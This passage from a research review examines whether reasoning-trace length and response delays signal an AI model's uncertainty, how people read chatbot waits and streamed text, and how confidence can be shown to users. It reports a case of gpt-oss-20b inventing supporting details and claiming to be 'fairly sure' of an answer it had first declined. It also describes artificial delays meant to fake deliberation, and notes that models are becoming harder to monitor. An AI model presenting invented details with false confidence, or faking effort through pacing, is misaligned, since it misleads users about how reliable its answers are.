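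The user's wait depends mostly on how long the answer is, how busy the company's servers are and what hardware they use. In one comparison in *TRACE* (2026), the same small model took about two seconds per item on a graphics card and about ten on an ordinary processor. This fivefold difference came from the hardware and had nothing to do with the question.

Reasoning models also do about the same work for each token, but the number of tokens they write before answering varies widely. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token trace takes five seconds and a 5,000-token trace takes 50. Zhai and colleagues say that users routinely wait tens of seconds for an answer to begin. To study whether such waits reflect doubt, researchers usually count the tokens, because the count doesn't depend on the server.

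### Trace length as a confidence signal

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models built by further training Qwen2.5, an open model. The models answered about 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, on subjects from trivia to medicine. The researchers took a shorter reasoning trace as a sign of more confidence and calculated how well trace length separated right answers from wrong ones.

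Average AUROCs for trace length ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 in the reasoning models, depending on the model and the prompt, and from 0.56 to 0.63 in the original Qwen2.5 models. Althoubi gives ranges of 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for the original models in a 2026 version of the study. The table shows the 2025 averages for the larger models when the prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

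| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (no reasoning training) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

The length of a model's reasoning indicated its uncertainty nearly as well as its stated confidence did. Putting the two measures on the same scale and adding them usually worked better than using either alone, so length contained some information that stated confidence left out. Length also worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence. In that respect it resembles a pause in speech, which a listener can use without asking the speaker how sure they are.

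The signal was weakest where the models made the most mistakes. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions on many subjects, the four larger reasoning models got fewer than half right, and length had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.60. On trivia questions, where they got more than three-quarters right, the AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.84.

### Whether reasoning training creates the signal

Devic and colleagues argue that reasoning training changes how length relates to accuracy. One possible cause is that GRPO, a common training method, divides the score for each response by its length. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer becomes 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token response but 0.0001 per token in a 10,000-token one. Training could therefore teach a model to write longer responses when it is wrong.

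To check this, the researchers trained a small model with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version that leaves out the division. Length had an average AUROC of 0.558 before training, 0.585 after ordinary GRPO and 0.591 after the corrected version. The division therefore can't be the whole explanation, though both improvements were small.

Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning training may not be necessary. On the MATH-500 problems, length had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 across the eight models he tested, and it worked as well with reasoning off as on. Gemma 3 27B, which had received no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC.

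Althoubi thinks the form of the questions explains the disagreement. Ordinary models also write out their working on mathematics problems, so the length of their answers can vary widely. It can vary less on multiple-choice questions about facts. In his data, length had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on open mathematics problems and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, and it lost more of its value than other signals when the type of question changed. This explanation seems right for mathematics, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from reasoning training on questions that ordinary models answer briefly.

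### When a long trace is a bad sign

The meaning of a long trace also depends on the model. Zhai and colleagues had four reasoning models answer 150 MATH-500 problems three times each. They sorted each model's 450 responses by length and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in six of the groups.

| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
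|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | 80% | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Third | 93% | 91% | 80% | 89% |
| Fifth | 84% | 87% | 80% | 76% |
| Eighth | 80% | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Ninth | 62% | 51% | 67% | 69% |
| Longest tenth | 44% | 24% | 73% | 84% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 44% as its reasoning traces got longer, so a long trace from that model was a strong warning. But Qwen3's answers were correct more often after its longest traces than after its medium-length ones. A user who had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to distrust answers with long traces would have distrusted good answers from Qwen3.

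The token limit may have caused part of the collapse. The researchers set it at 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's longest group averaged 4,525 words, much of it mathematics, which often takes several tokens per word. Some of those traces may have been cut off and marked wrong. Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, so the limit can't have affected it in the same way. Each group also contained only 45 responses, which makes small differences between groups unreliable.

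Zhai and colleagues think that DeepSeek-R1 writes long traces when it is struggling, while QwQ and Qwen3 write them out of habit. They support this by cutting correct traces short and making the model answer at once. On MATH-500, QwQ and Qwen3 did not need the last 91% of their steps on average, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-R1. Much of a long Qwen3 trace may be repeated checking that the model does routinely, even on easy problems.

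### What is normal for the model and the task

Listeners judge a pause partly by what is normal for the speaker, and readers need to judge the length of a model's reasoning trace the same way. In one experiment in *TRACE*, average trace length ranged from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 2,773 for DeepSeek-R1. A 1,500-token trace would be about three times the average for the first model and about half the average for the second.

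Trace length also depends on the task. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that traces were often longer on competition mathematics and generally shorter on legal questions. A developer could account for differences between models and tasks by comparing each trace with the same model's usual length on similar questions, much as De la Parra and Gallemore used executives' own prepared remarks as a baseline. Most users have no record of those usual lengths.

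Even with a good baseline, the length of a model's reasoning would often mislead about a single answer. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median length of reasoning traces for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right answers, depending on the set of questions. But the ranges overlapped too much to tell from length whether any particular answer was right.

### Hard questions and personal doubt

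When a person answers slowly, the question may be hard for everyone, or the person may be unsure of something most people know. The length of a model's reasoning likewise reflects both difficulty and doubt, without separating them.

Devic and colleagues tried to separate a model's uncertainty from a problem's difficulty using 10,000 mathematics problems graded for difficulty. Among problems of the same grade, the length of the reasoning still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But another language model had assigned the grades, and a problem it rated as easy may be hard for the model being tested.

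Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled more strictly for question difficulty. They collected 16 traces for each question from each of ten models and compared each trace with the model's average for that question. If a model averages 2,000 tokens on a problem, a 3,000-token trace counts as 1,000 tokens above average. In most of the models, longer traces for the same question were less likely to be right. Mallappa had found the same in one small model in an audit of token confidence.

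The length of a model's reasoning reflects both the difficulty of the question and the model's uncertainty, but a user with only one answer can't tell how much each contributes.

Length may also be a poor guide to how sure the model is by the time it answers. Ozaki and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, and found that changes in trace length weren't consistently linked to changes in confidence. A model can reason for thousands of tokens and still give one option nearly all the probability, as Welch and colleagues' results also suggest.

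### Hedges and failed attempts

The words in a reasoning trace might show a model's uncertainty more directly than the trace's length does. Devic and colleagues counted words such as "maybe" and "Alternatively", which tend to appear where a model's probability is spread over many possible next tokens. For OpenThinker2, counting the best single word for each set of questions gave an average AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.728 for length. The researchers picked those words after seeing which worked best, so the comparison is biased in favor of word counts.

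Longer traces have room for more hedges, and Althoubi found that this explained why hedges seemed to be a useful sign of uncertainty. For the smaller Qwen3 on MATH-500, counting hedges gave an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, about chance, after Althoubi controlled for length.

Reasoning training also seems to encourage such language whether or not it is informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that this training made models acknowledge uncertainty three to seven times as often, but that these acknowledgements had a weak or negative association with correct answers. Honest doubt should have a negative association, but where the association is weak, a "maybe" in a trace gives readers little reason to doubt the answer.

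Feng and colleagues found that the share of abandoned steps in a reasoning trace predicted wrong answers more consistently than the trace's length did. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagram the steps of each trace and mark those belonging to approaches that the reasoning model had given up. If six of a trace's 20 steps belong to abandoned approaches, its failed-step fraction is 0.3. This fraction predicted wrong answers in all ten models, in both mathematics and science.

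Claude could sometimes tell that a trace's final answer was wrong, which may have influenced what it marked as failed. But two further experiments support the finding. When the researchers generated 64 answers to each problem and chose the one whose trace had the smallest fraction marked as failed, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by up to 10%, more than when they chose by length. Removing the failed attempts from traces that had led to wrong answers also raised accuracy substantially.

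The second result suggests that failed attempts cause some errors as well as revealing them. Each new token depends on the text before it, so an abandoned approach can still influence the answer after the model has written that the approach was wrong. People can also find it hard to set aside a bad first guess.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, looked for similar signs without a second model. Phrases such as "let me try another way" were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. Wrong traces also tend to be longer, so this comparison partly measures length. For two other signs, the researchers compared traces of similar length from one small model. The wrong ones still contained more repeated calculations of the same numbers and, to a lesser extent, more self-contradictions.

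A reader could use such signs to judge how unsure a model is, as a listener does when a speaker says "1859, no, wait". But someone has to read or process the whole reasoning trace, and companies often don't show it.

### How longer thinking can produce false confidence

More reasoning can help a model solve a mathematics problem, because each step may bring it closer to the answer. It is less useful for recalling an obscure fact, such as the year someone won an award, because a model that never learned the year can't work it out from the question.

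Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions they had to answer from memory. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, then made them reason for longer by changing a setting or by adding "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. For most models, accuracy didn't consistently improve. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy barely changed.

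Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its average reasoning trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's rose by 25 points. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less.

One of its traces shows how this can happen. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b declined to say when a researcher had received an honour. With more reasoning, it suggested "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and eventually wrote that it was "fairly sure". A user who saw only the answer would not have known about the earlier doubt.

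Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They add that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. That is weaker support than it seems, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The increase in attempted answers is much better evidence that longer reasoning made the model too willing to answer.

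Unlike the other models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model more cautious, though this seems less common.

These results are compatible with Devic and colleagues' finding that length was a good signal of uncertainty on trivia. Devic and colleagues compared traces written under the same conditions, where a longer trace could reflect a harder search, while Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the traces longer. Similarly, if a quizmaster makes every player wait a minute before answering, the wait is no longer a sign of doubt, and some players may use it to talk themselves into a bad guess.

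### What else changes the length

Anyone who can adjust a model's reasoning effort can change how long it reasons without changing its knowledge. A developer could choose a low setting to make the model look decisive or a high one to make it look careful. Most users would notice only a longer or shorter wait.

Training affects length too. Zhai and colleagues point out that developers often reward reasoning models for right answers without penalizing extra tokens. In a simple mathematical model of this setup, they prove that no fixed average length is optimal, because another attempt might succeed and carries no penalty. The proof assumes that further work can't undo earlier progress, which seems doubtful given how failed attempts affected accuracy in Feng and colleagues' experiment. But the result helps explain why a model might keep writing long after it could have answered.

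The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models can also solve harder problems without visible reasoning. A short or missing reasoning trace is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model found a question easy.

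## How do people interpret an AI system's response time?

Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event and waits 20 seconds will probably guess why it took so long, even if the delay reveals nothing. Experiments on how people interpret such delays seem to contradict each other, largely because some varied what people read about a delay, while others varied how long people waited or how the text appeared.

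### Slow algorithms before chatbots

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, reported seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and received predictions from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm. They read that each prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was. They rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, but an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate.

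The researchers thought this was because people expect prediction to be hard for humans and easy for algorithms. In the third study, with 486 people, 81% said predicting sales was difficult for a person and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both people and algorithms. More effort made a colleague's prediction seem more accurate but didn't affect how accurate an algorithm's prediction seemed. The table gives their average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

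| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness lowered people's opinion of the algorithm's predictions much less than it raised their opinion of the colleague's. Perceived difficulty also doesn't fully explain why the algorithm's slow predictions seemed worse. If people simply ignored an algorithm's effort, its slow predictions should seem as good as its fast ones. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug.

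They then told participants that some predictions were easy, because plenty of information was available, and others very difficult. Slow predictions seemed more accurate when the task was difficult, which supports their explanation. But participants still responded differently to slowness in colleagues and algorithms, so difficulty can't be the only reason for the difference.

The last study tested whether people would act on these impressions. Two hundred people saw an algorithm's football predictions, each with a response time of about one to three seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each correct one. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league. This suggests that people may rely more on speed when they know little about the subject.

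But people didn't consistently distrust slow algorithms. In another study, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate even when they came from an algorithm, as long as they believed it had only average expertise. *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion in Fast and Slow Thinking Tasks* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) also found that students were less averse to an algorithm's advice when it responded slowly. The experiment had 116 participants, who could earn money for doing well.

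A delay can also give people time to evaluate an algorithm's advice. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied the speed of an algorithm that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to compare the algorithm's method of estimating with their own.

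These results date from before chatbots were common. In Efendić and colleagues' research, participants judged short predictions from a statistical program and read about the delays instead of experiencing them. A chatbot writes whole paragraphs in a conversational style, so people may interpret its delays more as they would a person's.

### Waiting for a chatbot to start

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of each answer. Everyone used GPT-4o, and once an answer started, it appeared at 25 tokens a second. The participants did three tasks with the chatbot's help, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend who was considering a career change.

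People who waited two seconds for an answer rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited longer did. The average ratings were 5.76 out of 7 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. People also rated the answers as more useful after nine seconds than after two (6.44 compared with 6.19). The delay had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the answers or how many prompts they sent.

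These differences are small, and the researchers found an effect on only two of the seven ratings they tested. The result for usefulness in particular could be due to chance. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they rated different answers from the same model, though random assignment should have made the answers about equally good in each group.

Many participants didn't consciously notice the wait. Only 27% of those in the two-second group reported a delay, compared with 66% in the nine-second group and 82% in the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed, about 31% thought the chatbot was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

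Other experiments suggest that the effect of a wait depends on what people see while they wait. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Some saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. When the panel stressed expertise, people rated the chatbot 72 out of 100 on average for understanding and trust, compared with 62 when there was no panel. A panel that stressed emotional support didn't significantly raise this score.

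The chatbot followed the same instructions in every group, so the panel was no evidence of the advice's quality. One participant still said that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem". Cox and colleagues varied the wait and the displayed text together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

In spoken conversation, people seem to judge an AI system less favorably when it takes a long time to reply. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 people talk to nine virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants rated the slowest characters as less competent than the fastest. When asked which character they liked least, 61% named one that had taken 6.5 seconds.

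Some characters filled the wait with a thoughtful gesture and a phrase like "Hmm, let's see". This made the longer delays seem shorter but didn't clearly improve ratings of competence. People normally reply to each other within a second or so, so a silence of several seconds can seem like a breakdown in the conversation. Users of a text chatbot have less reason to expect an immediate reply.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

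Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what happens when an answer appears all at once instead. Their evidence comes from compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie.

In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor's opening prompt matched one that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly showed either a new answer or a stored one. The developers meant stored answers to appear gradually, as new ones did, but the program cut the pauses short. Typically, a stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds.

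When chance alone decides which version of an answer a visitor gets, researchers can measure the effect of delivery. Chen and colleagues compared answers from the same model to the same prompt and found no sign that visitors who got stored answers differed from those who got new ones. The stored and new answers were about the same length. Yet among votes that weren't ties, showing an answer at once lowered its chance of winning by 26 percentage points.

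Each stored answer had been new when another visitor first saw it, so the researchers could also compare votes on identical texts. For 265 texts, visitors had cast decisive votes on both the streamed and the stored version. On average, a text won 57% of these votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. The votes in this comparison weren't randomly selected, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the random draw. But it shows that worse text doesn't fully explain why visitors rejected stored answers.

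Visitors could also label their votes. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The words were the same, so the text was no less accurate. Because the labels were optional and chosen along with the vote, visitors may have been justifying a preference instead of reporting a belief about the facts.

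Part of the penalty may have come from the contrast with an answer that was visibly still being written. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, which they did for 5.6% of answers when both were streamed. The rate for a stored answer was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a streamed answer and 1.4 points lower beside another stored one, so contrast made the penalty larger but can't explain all of it.

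One possible explanation is the labour illusion, in which people value a service more when they can see work being done for them. Chen and colleagues describe 2011 experiments by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton with simulated travel and dating websites. People valued the results more when they watched a display of the search than when identical results appeared at once. Changing how many sites the service actually searched made no difference. A streamed answer may likewise seem to have taken more work.

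But streaming may also just make text easier to read. People are more likely to skim a long answer that appears all at once, and may then think it superficial. Chen and colleagues propose showing everyone the same text at the same pace, but telling half that software sets the pace regardless of the work done. If that half values streaming less than the others do, people probably take it as a sign of effort.

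The random draw was also limited to prompts that several people had entered, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the analysis. The penalty might be larger or smaller for the questions people bring to a chatbot at work.

### What busy servers reveal about waiting

The draw can't show what happens when a streamed answer takes longer than usual. Comparing fast and slow answers wouldn't show this either, because hard questions and long answers take more time. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much longer each answer took than normal for that model and amount of text. They then looked for delays caused by busy servers.

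If a model is unusually slow for everyone else on a given day, it will probably be slow for you too, whatever you ask. The researchers used only this part of the variation in response time, so they could estimate the effect of waiting separately from the effect of asking a difficult question. The method assumes that a busy server affects people only by making answers slower. That may not be quite true, since congestion can also slow the rest of the website, and the models wrote slightly less reasoning on busy days.

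Streaming an answer more slowly did not detectably improve its chance of winning a vote. The estimated effect of doubling the time ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest penalty.

Slow answers discouraged people from continuing. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of 324,029 conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where people typically waited about one to two minutes. Votes couldn't measure this effect when both answers were slow, because visitors could only say which of the two was better.

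Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 to 2025. The evidence was clearest for the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 and similar models, the estimate based on congestion wasn't distinguishable from zero. People may also stop asking because they got what they needed, so fewer questions don't necessarily mean they were less satisfied.

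### How the results fit together

The studies conflict less once we separate the wait before an answer, the way the text unfolds and the total time.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Effect on people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Descriptions of fast and slow predictions | Slow algorithms usually seemed less accurate |
| Tan and colleagues | Waits of different lengths before text started streaming | Answers seemed less thoughtful after the shortest wait |
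| Maslych and colleagues | Silences of different lengths before speech | Slow characters seemed less competent |
| Chen and colleagues, random draw | Streamed text and text shown at once | Text shown at once lost more votes |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Normal and longer total times for streamed text | No detectable effect on votes |

How long an answer takes to start is separate from how fast the rest of its text appears. On compar:IA, neither answer appeared until both models had begun to respond, so a stored answer didn't start before the other one. It differed in how fast the rest of its text followed. The poor results of stored answers therefore don't show that people want a longer wait before the first word.

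The congestion result is also compatible with the findings of Tan and colleagues, who compared very short waits with moderate ones and found no further gain in perceived thoughtfulness between nine and 20 seconds. The typical compar:IA answer took 20 seconds to finish, so extra time probably wouldn't have made answers seem more thoughtful to most visitors. The visitors also chose between two answers, while Tan and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot after using it for three tasks, and an impression of thoughtfulness may be too weak to change a vote.

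### Human pauses and machine pauses

Listeners are usually less inclined to believe a person's answer after a pause, as Brennan and Williams found with recorded quiz replies. If a quiz player takes nine seconds to say "1859", they suspect that she can't remember. The same delay can make a chatbot's answer seem better, because some users suppose that the chatbot is thinking carefully.

Efendić and colleagues found that participants preferred slow predictions when they came from a colleague, so the contrast isn't simply between people and machines. They point out that a delay can suggest either doubt or effort. We expect people to know a date or not, so a pause before answering suggests they are struggling to remember. But we expect a prediction or a piece of advice to take some work, so a friend who instantly tells you to leave your job to become an artist may seem not to have thought about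 it.

Tan and colleagues used creative and advisory tasks, where a person's pause might also have seemed thoughtful, so the tasks may explain some of the apparent difference between humans and chatbots. A better test would give everyone the same quiz answers after the same delays, but tell half the participants that the answers came from a person and the other half that they came from a chatbot.

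People may still treat a chatbot's delays differently from a person's, since they can't compare them with their own experience or hear other signs of doubt. They could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a long delay. Longer reasoning often goes with wrong answers, so a user who takes a long wait as a sign of care may think better of an answer that needs more checking. That would be worse than ignoring the delay. The evidence for this danger is incomplete, because in Tan and colleagues' study, waiting made participants think the answers were more thoughtful but didn't make them trust the information more.

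### Adding a delay on purpose

Companies were slowing products down to suit people's expectations before chatbots existed. The blog post *Slower by Design* quotes a press report that the bank Wells Fargo slowed the eye scanner in its app because customers didn't realise it had worked. That delay helped customers believe something true, but a chatbot that holds back a finished answer for nine seconds to seem more thoughtful encourages a false belief about how it produced the answer.

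Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately pace the tools' responses, but they also see ethical problems. They cite a classification of deceptive designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slow pacing simulates mental effort. Users can't easily check how long the computation really took. People who know little about a subject may be especially likely to trust a slow answer too much, and in medicine or finance even a short artificial wait could do harm. Tan and colleagues recommend explaining deliberate pacing to users or letting them control it.

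Developers who add a delay to a chatbot's replies could test whether it is acceptable by telling users about it. People who like the pause because it gives them time to think should still like it after learning that it was added deliberately. If the delay works only while users believe that the chatbot is thinking, it depends on misleading them.

Park and colleagues' results are the best argument for an artificial delay, because slower advice helped people tell good advice from bad. In a summary of their work, they suggest that slowing an algorithm may be worthwhile when it helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole. A delay that made every answer seem more thoughtful, right or wrong, wouldn't have this benefit. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether waiting helped people spot mistakes, so their results can't justify a delay on these grounds.

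Someone who asks 20 questions a day would also spend over two minutes more waiting if the response time rose from two seconds to nine. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results don't support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful, since slower streaming didn't detectably do so and reduced follow-up questions.

Stored answers are a harder case. Showing one gradually might help people read it, as paragraph breaks do, but it might also make them think the model is writing the answer at that moment. Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether a readable pace helps users or only raises their opinion of the answer.

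A developer could make a chatbot pause longer when it is less likely to be right, much as people hesitate when unsure. But users might take the longer pause as a sign of more careful thought and rate the doubtful answers more highly. A written warning beside the doubtful claim could express the same uncertainty without making users wait.

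## How can confidence be shown on a screen or in a synthetic voice?

Displaying a chatbot's confidence is worthwhile only if the chatbot has information about its accuracy that its ordinary answers don't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by comparing three models' internal estimates with what people believed after reading the models' answers.

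Researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. They calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed 122 people 40 questions each, with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Another 179 people read explanations that the models had written after being told to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure. The table gives the AUROC for each source of confidence.

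| Model | Model's own estimate | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading wording that matched the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

People who read the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at judging the answers, although the models' estimates were fairly informative. They also trusted the answers too much. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 26 percentage points for readers and 10 for the model. Readers who thought they knew a subject well weren't reliably better at judging the answers.

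The choice of questions may exaggerate this overconfidence. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models did worse than usual. The small GPT-4o got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those it answered for the participants. The participants had no way of knowing that these questions were unusually hard for it.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them find errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine. Across the three models, readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest ones, but the difference wasn't reliable.

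### Matching the words to the estimate

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Participants saw sure and unsure wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, and the researchers later kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

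These cut-offs were chosen because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations. The simulation may also underestimate the benefit, because nobody used a chatbot with consistently informative hedges, so nobody could learn to rely on them.

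Matched wording didn't help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that option A is doubtful doesn't tell a reader whether B, C or D is right.

### What chatbots display now

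Most chatbots give users very little information about confidence. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), general warnings that the system can make mistakes are ubiquitous on the major platforms. These warnings are the same for every answer. UC Irvine noted in January 2025 that chatbots, including ChatGPT, didn't automatically indicate how confident they were.

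Unprompted hedges are still a weak guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reports that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, but because hedges were rare, the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The models also seldom mentioned gaps in the question. Some questions left out necessary context, such as which canal the questioner meant, so the models had to guess. They attempted 471 answers to such questions, and in only 27 did they state their assumption or point out the missing context before answering. A person would probably have asked what the questioner meant.

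### Hedges that help and hedges that only cause caution

A good hedge makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that measured both effects using a puzzle game, in which a "Worker" placed pieces following instructions from a "Helper" who couldn't see the board. The 210 participants read the messages and decided whether to accept the Worker's latest move.

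The table shows how often participants accepted correct and wrong moves. The last column is calculated from the reported difference between the two.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A generic message | 79% | 78% |
| A more detailed message | 79% | 57% |
| A hedged message | 74% | 36% |
| The board | 65% | 30% |
| A "self-hedged" message | 60% | 50% |

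The hedged messages more than halved the share of wrong moves that people accepted and only slightly reduced the share of correct moves they accepted. They helped about as much as seeing the board did. The "self-hedged" messages, in which the Worker apparently chose its own hedges, mostly made people more cautious. Only 42 people saw these messages, in an exploratory part of the experiment, but the contrast suggests that hedges help when they appear in the right places.

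The exact wording matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is uncertainty, but..." did. Perhaps the second phrase sounds like a remark about the subject rather than the answer.

Developers could also restrict a chatbot to phrases that people interpret similarly. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people largely agree on what "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean, but not on what "possible" means. A list that works in English may not work in other languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that native speakers of different languages interpret expressions of confidence differently.

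### Percentages and diagrams

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of words, but it can still be wrong. Terranova and colleagues compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated and the models' stated numbers the worst. A chatbot that displays its own stated percentage therefore gives users a poor estimate that looks precise.

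Villavicencio and colleagues compared four displays of the same answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no confidence information. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score, and a fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

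The single score made people slightly less confident in their own final answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25 with no display), but not more accurate. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% without the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but the group with no display showed a similar tendency, so the score may not have been the reason.

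The diagram reduced people's confidence in their own answers further, to 3.96, and made them check less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But people's accuracy didn't improve, so the diagram didn't help them judge answers any better than the checking it replaced.

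None of the displays improved accuracy, perhaps because the estimates were poor or the questions too hard. Another possible reason is that the researchers balanced the questions for correctness and amount of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, no display could have helped people find the errors.

### Highlighting doubtful words

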